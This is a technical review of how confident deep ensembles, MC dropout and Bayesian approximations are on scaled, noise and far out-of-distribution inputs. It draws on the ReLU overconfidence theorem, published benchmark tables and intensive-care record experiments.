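# How confident deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are on scaled, noise and far out-of-distribution inputs

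## What is confidence far from the training data, and how is it measured?

A neural network that classifies images computes a probability for each class in a fixed list and picks the class with the highest one. That highest probability is called the network's confidence. On pictures that resemble the training data, a confidence of 0.98 should mean that the top class is right about 98 times in 100. If a picture belongs to none of the classes, the top class is always wrong, but the probabilities still add up to one and the network still produces a confidence.

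An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training data. It is "far" when it shares neither classes nor appearance with that data, as when a network trained on handwritten digits receives a photograph of a classroom or a square of random pixels. With C classes, the sensible confidence far from the data is 1/C, which means that every class gets the same probability. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) take this value as the ideal in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*.

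Single networks often give much higher values. Two popular remedies average several predictions without changing the network's design. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo (MC) dropout averages several runs of one network with random units switched off. Researchers have disagreed about these methods from early on. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) reported that ensembles "express higher uncertainty on out-of-distribution examples". *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cited a study of medical diagnosis and said that ensembles and dropout are useful on ordinary data but "cannot be used for out-of-distribution detection". The disagreement is partly about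 wording, because uncertainty can be higher without being high, and detecting an unusual input is different from giving it low confidence.

### Softmax, ReLU networks and scaled inputs

The last step of nearly every classifier is the softmax function. The earlier layers produce one real number per class, the logit fₖ. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so only the differences between logits matter. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the logits by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, raises the top class's probability to 0.99995.

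ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network alternates linear maps with this function, which makes it piecewise affine. It divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this property, as does leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

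Now take an input x and multiply every entry by a scaling factor α (some papers write δ). As α grows, the point αx travels along a straight ray from the origin, and sooner or later it enters a region that stretches to infinity and never leaves it. From there on the gaps between the logits change at a constant rate, and softmax does to them what it did to 20, 10 and 0. Hein and colleagues made this into a theorem, which they posted in 2018 and presented at a computer-vision conference in 2019. For a ReLU classifier and almost every x,

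maxₖ [ exp fₖ(αx) / Σᵣ exp fᵣ(αx) ] → 1 as α → ∞.

"Almost every" excludes only a set of directions with zero volume. The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it. They also point out that temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one constant, cannot remove the effect, because a larger α offsets a larger constant.

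The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it does not apply directly to valid images, and a network's behaviour on noise or an unrelated dataset has to be tested by experiment. The theorem also depends on the architecture. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) restates the result and argues that its scope is often overstated, since it is about ReLU networks. High confidence far from the training data is not inherent to classification. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training points, have confidence approaching 1/C far from those points.

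*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) found the same pattern in two-class experiments. Fully connected ReLU models had low or zero average uncertainty on OOD data, regardless of the number of training points. A Gaussian process classifier, which has no ReLU layers, started with high uncertainty on OOD data and lost some of it as the training data grew. The paper suggests the ReLU mechanism as a possible explanation but does not isolate it in a separate test.

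### What averaging can do

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build a deep ensemble by training M networks of the same design, each with its own random starting weights and its own random order of the training data, then averaging their class probabilities with equal weight. Their default is M = 5. Every network sees the whole training set, because training on random resamples made the results worse in their tests. They also offered adversarial training, which adds slightly perturbed examples, as an option. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a paper on astronomical detections, still averages the members' probabilities this way.

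Dropout was first used only in training, where it switches off a random selection of units at each step. Normally, all units are on at test time. MC dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, keeps dropout active at test time. It sends the same input through the network several times, with a new random selection (a mask) each time, and averages the class probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe it as an ensemble whose members share weights.

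Suppose five ensemble members each assign probability 1 to a single class. If three predict class A and two predict class B, the average is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the confidence is 0.6. If all five predict A, the confidence is 1.0. When members are this confident, averaging lowers the confidence only if they predict different classes.

The theorem applies to each member of the ensemble because each is a ReLU network. Along almost every ray, each member's probability for one class therefore approaches 1, and the ensemble's confidence approaches the largest share of members that favour the same class. For five members, the possible limits are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With two classes the limit cannot be below 0.6, and with ten classes it cannot be below 0.2, twice the ideal value. For a related setting in which only one input feature grows, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your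 Limits* that the uncertainty of ensembles and MC dropout approaches a fixed level. Their experiments suggest that this level depends on how much the members disagree.

Averaging probabilities rather than logits matters here. The average of several ReLU networks' logits is also piecewise affine, so the theorem applies to it as it does to one network. If the averaged slopes differ between classes, the confidence again tends to 1, however the members are split.

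For any input whatever, near or far, an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. Write pₘ(c) for the probability that member m gives to class c, sₘ for that member's own confidence, and c* for the class that comes out on top in the ensemble. Then

(1/M) Σₘ pₘ(c*) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ sₘ, because pₘ(c*) ≤ sₘ for every m.

The two sides are equal only when c* is a top class of every member. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, give the same inequality summed over a set of inputs. They were concerned with ordinary test data and saw the effect as a problem, because averaging makes the ensemble underconfident when the members' probabilities are already accurate. Averaging therefore lowers confidence on real images as well as on strange ones.

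The inequality guarantees that a deep ensemble is, on average over random starts, less confident than a single network trained by the same procedure as its members, so an experiment can add only the size of the drop. MC dropout has no such guarantee, because its members are networks with units missing, while the usual baseline runs with all units on. The inequality therefore allows the average over masks to be more confident than that baseline.

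There is also some reason to expect dropout masks to disagree less than separate networks. Ulmer and Cinà cite evidence that dropout-like methods tend to explore one solution of the training problem, while ensemble members often find several. We can't infer from this tendency how often the members' top classes will differ on a given noise image.

Many of the experiments also include the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of one trained network and averages predictions over weights drawn from it. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) used a standard approximation for this average to prove that, for two-class ReLU networks, confidence approaches a limit below one as the input is scaled up. In their later paper on infinite features, they acknowledge that this limit can still be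 well above 1/C.

### The test inputs

Scaled inputs, made by multiplying every pixel of a test image or noise image by α, test the theorem directly. In *Being Bayesian*, Kristiadi and colleagues used 2,000 uniform noise images, with α = 100 for two-class networks and α = 2,000 for networks with more classes. They acknowledge that the scaled inputs are no longer images, but argue that the test is informative for problems where inputs have no natural bound.

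Unscaled noise stays within the valid pixel range. To make uniform noise, a random generator draws each pixel independently and evenly from that range, which produces a fine grey or coloured grain. Smoothed noise has soft light and dark patches instead. To make it, experimenters shuffle the pixels of a real image, blur the result and then stretch the contrast, which blurring reduces. Hein and colleagues start from shuffled training images in half the cases and from uniform noise in the other half, and apply a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation between 1.0 and 2.5. Papers tend to label both kinds "noise", although a network need not treat them alike.

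For unrelated datasets, the experiments draw on a small stock of public image collections:

- MNIST has handwritten digits, EMNIST handwritten letters, and Fashion-MNIST articles of clothing, all in grey.
- SVHN has photographs of house numbers.
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have small colour photographs of objects and animals, in 10 and 100 classes.
- LSUN has photographs of scenes, among them classrooms.

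A network trained on one image collection receives the test images of another. The distance between the two collections varies a great deal. House numbers are far from CIFAR-10, but the photographs in CIFAR-100 look much like those in CIFAR-10 even though the classes differ. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise. For networks trained on digits, this helped a lot on images of clothing but much less on handwritten letters.

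### Low confidence and good separation

The simplest summary of an experiment is the mean maximum confidence (MMC), the classifier's confidence averaged over all inputs in a test set, as a percentage.

Two other common measures show how well confidence separates real test images from OOD inputs. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real test image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD input. At 100%, every real test image gets a higher confidence than every OOD input, 50% is chance, and below 50% the OOD inputs usually get the higher confidence. The FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the real test images, so lower is better.

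Predictive entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c) summed over the classes, depends on the whole averaged prediction, while confidence is only its largest entry. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches log C for C classes, about 2.30 for ten, when the probability is even. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. With ten classes, a prediction with confidence 0.6 has an entropy of 0.67 if one other class holds the remaining 0.4, and 1.55 if the other nine share it equally. Some studies also compute AUROC with entropy, or with a measure of the spread between members, instead of confidence.

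AUROC and FPR@95 depend only on the order of the scores. A classifier that gives every real test image a confidence of 0.999 and every noise image 0.998 would have an AUROC of 100% and an FPR@95 of zero, even though it is almost certain about noise. If a classifier gave every image 0.15, real or not, its AUROC would be 50% even though it has no overconfidence.

A network can be more confident on noise than another network and still be better at separating noise from real images. On smoothed noise, Hein and colleagues found an MMC of 72.0% for an ordinary single network trained on SVHN and 61.4% for one trained on CIFAR-100. Yet the SVHN network separated noise from real images far better, with an AUROC of 94.3% against 67.2% and an FPR@95 of 32.5% against 92.8%. This is because its MMC on its own test set was 98.0%, well above its MMC on noise, while the CIFAR-100 network's was only 75.1%.

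Confidence can also fall without any gain in separation. Temperature scaling on a two-class network moves all confidences towards one half and keeps their order, apart from ties caused by rounding values close to 1. In *Being Bayesian*, it lowered the MMC on scaled noise from 98.8% to 95.9% for a network that distinguishes two of the SVHN digits, but the AUROC stayed at 50.5%. The standard deviation of that AUROC over ten trials was 42 points, so the runs varied widely around a chance-level average. An ensemble can also lower confidence without improving separation if averaging lowers it about as much on the real images as on the noise.

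### From a mean to a frequency

An MMC of 74% could come from a classifier that gives about 0.74 to every input, or from one that is certain about most inputs and undecided about the rest. Anyone who wants to know how often the confidence is close to one needs the share p of inputs above some threshold t, and the published tables mostly give the mean m. The mean does constrain the share. Inputs above t contribute at most 1 each to the average and the others at most t, so m ≤ p + (1 − p)t. In the other direction, inputs above t contribute at least t and the others at least 1/C, so m ≥ pt + (1 − p)/C. Solving both for p gives

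(m − t)/(1 − t) ≤ p ≤ (m − 1/C)/(t − 1/C),

where a lower bound under 0 counts as 0 and an upper bound over 1 counts as 1. Only one side is ever informative: the lower bound is positive only when the mean exceeds the threshold, and the upper bound is below 1 only when the mean falls short of it.

With ten classes, a mean confidence of 0.999 and a threshold of 0.99, the lower bound is 0.009/0.01, so at least 90% of the inputs have a confidence above 0.99. With a mean of 0.739 and a threshold of 0.9, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 0.639/0.8, or about 80%. All inputs might have a confidence of exactly 0.739, or about four in five might be just above 0.9 with the rest near 0.1. You can tell very little from a mean in this range about how often the classifier is nearly certain.

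The lower bound in the first case is sensitive to rounding. A printed mean of 99.9% may stand for any value from 99.85% to 99.95%, so the share of inputs guaranteed to have confidence above 0.99 ranges from 85% to 95%. The bound multiplies any error in the mean m by 1/(1 − t), which is 100 at a threshold t of 0.99 and 10 at 0.9. With the threshold at 0.9, the same printed mean guarantees that at least 98.5% of the inputs are above it, even in the worst case of rounding. If a table prints only two decimals, a mean of 1.00 may be as low as 0.995, which guarantees only that at least half of the inputs are above 0.99.

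The plus-or-minus figures beside many published means do not narrow the range. In the tables of *Being Bayesian*, they give the variation between repeated trials, and a mean can be very stable from trial to trial even when confidence differs widely between inputs.

Directly counting the inputs that receive high confidence avoids these problems. Hein and colleagues tested single networks by scaling uniform noise until the confidence reached 99.9%, moving the pixels back into the valid range, and counting how many images still had a confidence above 95%. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images did, depending on the training set.

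## Does confidence fall when inputs are multiplied by a large factor?

The theorem about scaled inputs describes a limit, but experiments can only test finite factors. Researchers have used factors of 100, 255, 2,000 and 10,000. At factors this large, a single ReLU network's confidence is usually close to 100%, and often higher than on real test images. There is much less evidence on deep ensembles and MC dropout, because most of the experiments left both out. That evidence comes mainly from methods that average over many versions of one trained network, and from a 2020 test of dropout on images in the wrong pixel range.

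### Single networks

Kristiadi and colleagues' main experiment in *Being Bayesian* used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100. They multiplied 2,000 uniform noise images by α = 2,000 and averaged the results over ten trials. The table gives the MMC in percent, with real test images in the first column of figures and scaled noise in the others.

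| Training set | Single network, real images | Single network | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal Laplace | Kronecker-factored Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| SVHN | 98.5 | 98.7 | 27.5 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

None of the paper's eight tables, including those in the appendix, has a column for deep ensembles or MC dropout.

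Every network was more confident on scaled noise than on its own test images. The gap was widest for CIFAR-100, at 18 points. The AUROC was therefore close to its worst possible value: 0.1% for MNIST, 10.9% for CIFAR-10, 11.9% for SVHN and 2.8% for CIFAR-100. Using a confidence threshold to filter out the noise would have removed real images first. Temperature scaling changed mean confidence on noise by at most 0.3 points.

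Allowing for rounding, we can use these means and the earlier bounds to calculate the minimum share of images with high confidence. Confidence was above 0.9 on at least 99.5% of the scaled noise images for MNIST, 94.5% for CIFAR-100, and 86.5% for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It was above 0.99 on at least 95% for MNIST and 45% for CIFAR-100, but the means for CIFAR-10 and SVHN are too low to give a minimum at this threshold.

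For two-class networks, Kristiadi and colleagues used a scaling factor of α = 100 and built each problem from the two classes that were hardest to tell apart in the full dataset. The single networks had a mean maximum confidence (MMC) between 98.8% and 100.0% on the scaled noise, where the ideal is 50%. Single networks also became overconfident on real test images when the researchers gradually scaled them up, with or without temperature scaling.

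One reason to read these numbers with some care is that the 2,000 noise images are less varied than their number suggests. Scaling an input doesn't change its direction, so only the direction matters in the limit. If pixels are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected product of matching pixels in two independent images is 1/4, and the expected square of a pixel is 1/3. The cosine similarity of the two images is then about 0.75. All the noise images therefore point roughly towards plain grey, and a network may well treat most of them alike.

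The ten trials probably don't add much variety either. For the networks with more than two classes, the single network's MMC on each unrelated image collection has a standard deviation of 0.0 across trials. Retraining would almost certainly have produced some variation, so the trials seem to have reused one trained network per dataset. This makes it harder to predict from these results how an ensemble would behave, because an ensemble depends on the differences between separately trained networks.

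Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, tested more directions and trained each network five times. One test multiplied uniform noise by 10,000. The other moved a noise image a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. That distance is spread over all the pixels, so a typical pixel value in a small colour image changes by only about 180. Ordinary single networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had an FPR@95 between 99.4% and 100% in both tests, so the failure also occurs in directions other than grey.

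The MMC of 99.5% in the 2020 experiment is much stronger evidence of near-certainty than an FPR@95 of 100%. The FPR@95 threshold may be quite low for CIFAR-100, so inputs could all exceed it without confidence being near one.

Rashid and colleagues also point out an exception to the theorem. Layer normalisation rescales a network's hidden values for each input, so the logits after it stay bounded and confidence cannot tend to one. Confidence can still be high, because a bounded gap between logits can be large. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-18 uses, does not bound the logits on far inputs.

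### Training on noise and outliers

One way to reduce overconfidence in each network before averaging several of them is to train it on unusual inputs and penalise high confidence there. This lowers confidence on similar inputs, but usually fails when the inputs are scaled up.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks trained with the noise-based method of Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the MMC was 100.0% for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 99.3% for CIFAR-100, but 17.9% for SVHN. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network towards equal class probabilities on a large set of unrelated images. With this method, the CIFAR-10 network had an MMC of 10.8% on ordinary photographs of house numbers, close to the ideal value of 10%. On scaled noise, its MMC was 99.1%, and the networks for the other three datasets had MMCs of 99.7% or higher.

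Another approach adds a class for inputs that belong to none of the others and trains it on outliers. Rashid and colleagues tested an ordinary extra class against noise multiplied by 10,000 and found an FPR@95 of 0% on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 53.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on SVHN. The error bars on the 20% and 80% figures are 20 points, which is what five runs give if each either fails or succeeds completely. The 20% average therefore most likely comes from one failure and four successes. The extra class only adds one more logit that changes linearly along the ray, and whether that logit grows fastest seems to depend on the run.

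Their own method, PreLoad, changes how fast the extra logit grows. Write G(x) for the values in the last hidden layer. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of these values plus a constant. The extra logit is a weighted sum of their squares, with positive weights:

z(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ Gⱼ(x)² + b, with every wⱼ > 0.

When scaling makes the hidden values grow in proportion to α, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to α, but the extra logit grows with α² and eventually exceeds them all. Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of an original class then cannot tend to one. PreLoad had an FPR@95 of 0.0% in every far-away test. A method that fits a mixture of Gaussians to the hidden values of an ordinary network did equally well on these inputs but much worse on realistic ones.

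The comparison covers nine methods, but neither a deep ensemble nor MC dropout is among them.

### Averaging over versions of one network

Of the three Laplace methods in the table above, the last-layer method varies only the final layer's weights. The other two vary the weights of all layers, but the diagonal method varies them independently, while the Kronecker-factored method accounts for some correlations between weights in the same layer.

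All three lowered the confidence a great deal on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100. The last-layer method came closest to the ideal there, but on MNIST it barely helped, with an MMC of 99.9%. The mathematics of the two-class case shows how both outcomes are possible. Far out on a ray, the average logit is roughly mα and its variance over the sampled weights is roughly vα². The standard approximation then gives

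confidence ≈ σ( |m|α / √(1 + (π/8)vα²) ) → σ( |m| / √(πv/8) ) as α → ∞,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The factor α cancels, and what remains is the size of m compared with the standard deviation √v. If √v is ten times |m|, the limit is 0.54. If √v is a third of |m|, the limit is 0.99. A Laplace approximation with a very narrow Gaussian is therefore nearly as confident as the single network it came from. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that this happened on MNIST, perhaps because of the architecture or the training procedure.

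The test also favoured the Laplace methods somewhat. The experimenters chose the width of the Gaussian prior, which affects v, to give high confidence on held-out real images and low confidence on uniform noise. That noise was unscaled, but it points in the same directions as the scaled noise in the test. A deep ensemble trained in the ordinary way is not tuned like this. The Laplace methods also lowered confidence on real images, most of all for the two-class networks. On the two hardest CIFAR-10 classes, for instance, the last-layer method's MMC was 50.6% on scaled noise, but MMC on real images fell from 96.3% to 76.4%.

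In their paper on infinite features, Kristiadi and colleagues scaled 1,000 test images from each of the four datasets by α and plotted the average confidence of the last-layer Laplace approximation against α. The confidence levelled off above 1/C on all four, and on MNIST it stayed far above the ideal value of 0.1. Their remedy adds variance that grows with α³, so the fraction in the formula above shrinks like 1/√α and the confidence tends to 1/C. In the plots, the confidence reached 1/C at a fairly small α, and the remedy had little effect on it at α = 1.

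The same paper reports a second experiment at α = 2,000, with 2,000 uniform noise images, for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It includes SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training and draws networks from it. With ten draws, SWAG had an MMC of 63.5% on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% on SVHN. The Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation had an MMC of 64.5% and 63.4%, close to the 61.8% and 62.4% in the earlier paper. With the added variance, the MMC of both methods fell to between 27.5% and 29.9%.

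SWAG is the closest method to a deep ensemble in either paper because it averages the class probabilities of several complete networks, but those networks all come from one training run. Deep ensembles appear only in the infinite-feature paper's tests on unscaled inputs, where the authors call them a strong baseline. None of that paper's tables has a column for dropout.

### What a deep ensemble might do

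At a large enough α, SWAG's averaged confidence is close to the share of its ten sampled networks that predict the most popular class, as it is for an ensemble. If each network picked one of ten classes independently and uniformly at random, the largest share would be 27.5% on average, not 10%, because ten random picks rarely all fall on different classes.

Both SWAG and the Kronecker-factored method reached exactly this value, 27.5%, on SVHN once Kristiadi and colleagues had added the extra variance. It is the mean confidence that complete uncertainty produces when there are only ten samples and each makes a confident prediction. Plain SWAG was far above that level, with means of 63.5% on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% on SVHN, which correspond to about six and five of the ten networks agreeing.

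The same calculation gives a rough range for a deep ensemble of five networks on a ten-class problem. If each member chose a class independently, with all ten equally likely, the MMC on heavily scaled inputs would be about 36%. If the members always agreed, it would match that of the single networks, which was 98.7% for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

It is hard to guess where an actual ensemble would fall between these values. Separately trained networks probably disagree more than draws from one training run, which would lower the confidence below SWAG's. But at the same level of disagreement, the largest share of the votes is higher with five votes than with ten, and networks trained on the same photographs may tend to predict the same class when the input is a very bright grey. Settling this requires an experiment, which would take little compute: training five networks, scaling the noise and counting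 how often all five predict the same class.

Even a measured mean confidence might not determine how often a model is nearly certain. SWAG's mean of 63.5% on CIFAR-10 could occur with no images above 0.9 confidence, or with about two thirds of them above it.

### Dropout on images in the wrong pixel range

The most direct evidence on MC dropout comes from Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*. They trained networks on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, then tested them on images left in the original range of 0 to 255, which amounts to a scaling factor of α = 255. They call such inputs "out-of-domain". This test is more practical than noise multiplied by 2,000, because forgetting to normalise the images would have the same effect.

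Charpentier and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN photographs of house numbers, once in the correct range and once multiplied by 255. The results are detection scores, not confidences. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), with CIFAR-10 test images as the positive class. To calculate it, one ranks all the images from most to least confident and, at each CIFAR-10 image, finds the share of images ranked so far that come from CIFAR-10. The score is the average of those shares.

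Unlike AUROC, this score is not 50% at chance. It depends on the mix of images. A fifth of CIFAR-10 is 12,000 images and the SVHN test set has 26,032, so if the experiment used all of them, a fraction π = 0.316 of the mix is real, and random ordering scores about 31.6%. The score cannot reach zero either. If every SVHN image ranks above every CIFAR-10 image, it is still

1 + ((1 − π)/π) ln(1 − π) ≈ 17.8%.

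| Method and architecture | Confidence score, correct range | Confidence score, × 255 | Second score, correct range | Second score, × 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, small convolutional network | 72.94 | 28.3 | 41.68 | 47.1 |
| Posterior Network, small convolutional network | 72.83 | 100.0 | 72.82 | 100.0 |
| MC dropout, VGG16 | 51.39 | 51.38 | 53.64 | 53.66 |
| Posterior Network, VGG16 | 80.21 | 91.35 | 77.71 | 99.25 |

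The second score replaces confidence with another measure of certainty, which for dropout is low variance between runs in the probability of the predicted class. Each figure is an average over five trained models.

With the small convolutional network, multiplying the house numbers by 255 cut the dropout score from 72.9% to 28.3%, which is below chance. The CIFAR-10 images and their confidences were the same in both tests, so the score must have fallen because confidence on the house numbers rose. Before scaling, the house numbers usually received lower confidence than the CIFAR-10 images, but afterwards they usually received higher confidence. This is good evidence that averaging over dropout masks does not stop confidence from rising with scale.

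How high confidence rose is less clear. A score at the floor of 17.8% would mean that even the least confident scaled image outranked the most confident real one. Since a trained classifier is normally almost certain about at least some real images, its confidence on every scaled image would have to be near one. Two other methods in the same comparison, both called prior networks, scored between 17.8% and 20.3% with the small architecture. They are single networks trained to be uncertain on uniform noise in the valid range, so training on noise did not make them uncertain on scaled inputs either. Dropout's 28.3% is well above the floor. The network was right on only 72% of real images, and its typical confidence on them may have been well below one, so scaled images could outrank many real ones without the network being almost certain about them.

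The second score, 47.1% with a standard error of 3.3 points, is above chance, so the runs tended to vary more on scaled house numbers than on real images. This suggests that the predictions did not all agree across dropout masks. If most masks give nearly all the probability to one class and a few give it to another, the averaged confidence is still fairly high, but the variance is large. On an ambiguous real photograph, every mask might give about 0.6 to the same class, which means lower confidence and almost no variance. The scores are consistent with such a split between masks, but they don't establish it.

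The VGG16 row is odd because multiplying the inputs by 255 changed dropout's confidence score by only 0.01 points and its second score by 0.02, but moved the confidence scores of the other three VGG16 methods by 11 to 26 points. The dropout network may have received the same images both times, for instance because a preprocessing step put them back into the normal range. Without a repeat of the experiment, this row is not good evidence that a larger network makes dropout robust to scaling.

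Posterior Network itself handled the scaled images well. It maps an input to a small set of features and estimates, for each class c, how densely the training data of that class fill the surrounding region. With Nc training images of class c and a density qc at that point, the probability of class c is

(1 + Nc qc) / (C + Σₖ Nₖ qₖ).

Far from all the training data, the densities are close to zero and every class gets a probability of 1/C. Charpentier and colleagues also plotted the predictive entropy on the scaled house numbers, and it was close to 2.30, the maximum for ten classes. So there is direct evidence of low confidence as well as good separation for their own method.

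The CIFAR-10 comparison covered only methods that train a single network, which excludes deep ensembles. The paper did test both an ensemble and dropout on Sensorless Drive, a tabular dataset with 49 measurements per record and 11 classes. The out-of-distribution inputs there were records from two classes left out of training, not records multiplied by a factor. The confidence score was 50.0% for the ensemble, 35.4% for dropout and 72.9% for the standard version of Posterior Network. Charpentier and colleagues observed that tabular data were generally harder for the competing methods. They suggest this is because the measurements have no natural bounds, so a new record can fall outside the 0 to 1 range seen in training even without deliberate scaling.

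## What happens when one feature of a tabular record is scaled?

A tabular record is a row of measurements, such as a patient's heart rate, blood sugar and temperature. Unlike pixels, most measurements have no fixed range, and ordinary mistakes can multiply them. One hospital may record the oxygen content of a patient's air supply as a fraction (0.4) and another as a percentage (40). A missing decimal point turns a temperature of 37.2 degrees into 372. Such errors often affect only one measurement, so the relevant test scales a single feature instead of the whole input.

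### The theory for one growing feature

Ulmer and Cinà prove that four scores each approach a fixed value as one feature grows: the highest probability, predictive entropy, variance between members and mutual information. Their theorem assumes that every logit of every member keeps a nonzero slope in that feature.

Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions, so it is high only when the members disagree.

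Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably detect far inputs. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because an ensemble's uncertainty could settle at a fixed level above that of every real record, and the ensemble would then detect every corrupted record. Ulmer and Cinà accept that detection could in theory succeed with diverse members, but argue that it often fails in practice.

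They expect the condition on slopes to hold nearly everywhere. It fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the growing feature, because the prediction does not depend on that feature there. In one of their examples, 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero slope, all in the same region. The theorem does not cover features with only a few discrete values. They leave open whether the theorem extends to GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

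In a network with one hidden layer, hidden unit j is on when wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive. Once feature d is scaled up far enough, its term outweighs the rest of that sum, so the sign of the term decides whether the unit is on. The same units are then on for every patient whose value of d has the same sign. The logits have the same slopes for all these patients, so the network predicts the same class for them. The same argument applies layer by layer in deeper networks, unless weights cancel exactly.

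Each member's eventual prediction therefore depends on which feature grew and in which direction, but not on the patient's other measurements. The ensemble's confidence approaches the same value for all patients with the same feature scaled in the same direction.

### Intensive-care records

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested this kind of corruption on two intensive-care datasets, MIMIC-III, from one hospital in Boston, and eICU, from many hospitals across the United States. After filtering, they had 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU. The models used the first 48 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, which happened in about 13% of stays.

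The 588 features are six statistics, such as the minimum and the mean, computed over seven parts of the time series for each of 14 clinical variables. Four of the six statistics scale with the measurement, so a wrong unit for body temperature would change 28 features at once. Multiplying one feature therefore changes less of the record than a real unit error would.

The comparison included logistic regression, a single ReLU network with and without temperature scaling, MC dropout, and Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a probability distribution for every weight. It also included an ordinary deep ensemble and two variants. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each member trains on a different subset of the data. In an anchored ensemble, training penalizes each member for moving its weights away from its own randomly chosen point.

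Ulmer and colleagues picked a feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record, and used AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separated the altered records from the originals. They did this for 100 features per model and averaged the scores.

For most models, the score fell as the factor grew, to values that Ulmer and colleagues describe as much worse than random guessing. An ideal method's score would rise towards 100%. This fall happened with the ordinary ensemble, the bootstrapped ensemble, MC dropout, the single networks and logistic regression. The results for the two hospital collections were similar. *Trust Issues* presents the scores for each method and factor as heat maps, and its text describes the trend without giving numbers.

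In this task, a score below 50% requires high confidence on the altered records, because confidence on real records is already high. A network that gave every patient the average risk of death would have a confidence of 87%, and a reasonably calibrated network has a mean confidence at least that high on real records.

The way the researchers prepared the data may have pulled the AUROC towards 50%. They rescaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and replaced missing values with the mean. If they applied the factor after this step, a missing value stayed at zero whatever the factor, so records missing that feature would be identical to the originals.

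### Which scores rose with the factor?

Changing the uncertainty score did not fix the problem for the ordinary ensemble or for dropout. Ulmer and colleagues used confidence and entropy for single networks. They used entropy, mutual information and the standard deviation of the predicted probability of death for methods that average several predictions. They report the same downward trend with every score.

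The table shows three ways a ten-member ensemble could split when the factor is large enough for each member to be certain of its own answer. It compares them with an ordinary record, on which the members' probabilities of death range from 0.11 to 0.15.

| Record | Confidence | Entropy | Standard deviation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary record | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
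| Scaled, all ten agree | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaled, nine against one | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Scaled, six against four | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

With two classes, confidence and entropy always rank records the same way. The scaled record with a nine-to-one split still looks more certain than the ordinary one on both measures. Standard deviation and mutual information are much more sensitive to disagreement, so the scaled record looks far more uncertain than the ordinary one on these measures even if only one member disagrees. If all ten members agree, though, all four measures indicate zero uncertainty.

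At large factors, the AUROC for standard deviation or mutual information should therefore be close to the share of altered records on which the members disagreed. Since the AUROC for these scores also fell well below chance, the members of the ordinary ensemble probably agreed on more than half of the altered records, with an averaged confidence near one. This inference rests on the paper's description of the trend, not on a count. It is somewhat weaker for dropout, because random masks already produce some spread on real records, and the spread from one disagreeing mask among many might not be noticeably larger. Even so, nearly all the masks must have agreed on most altered records.

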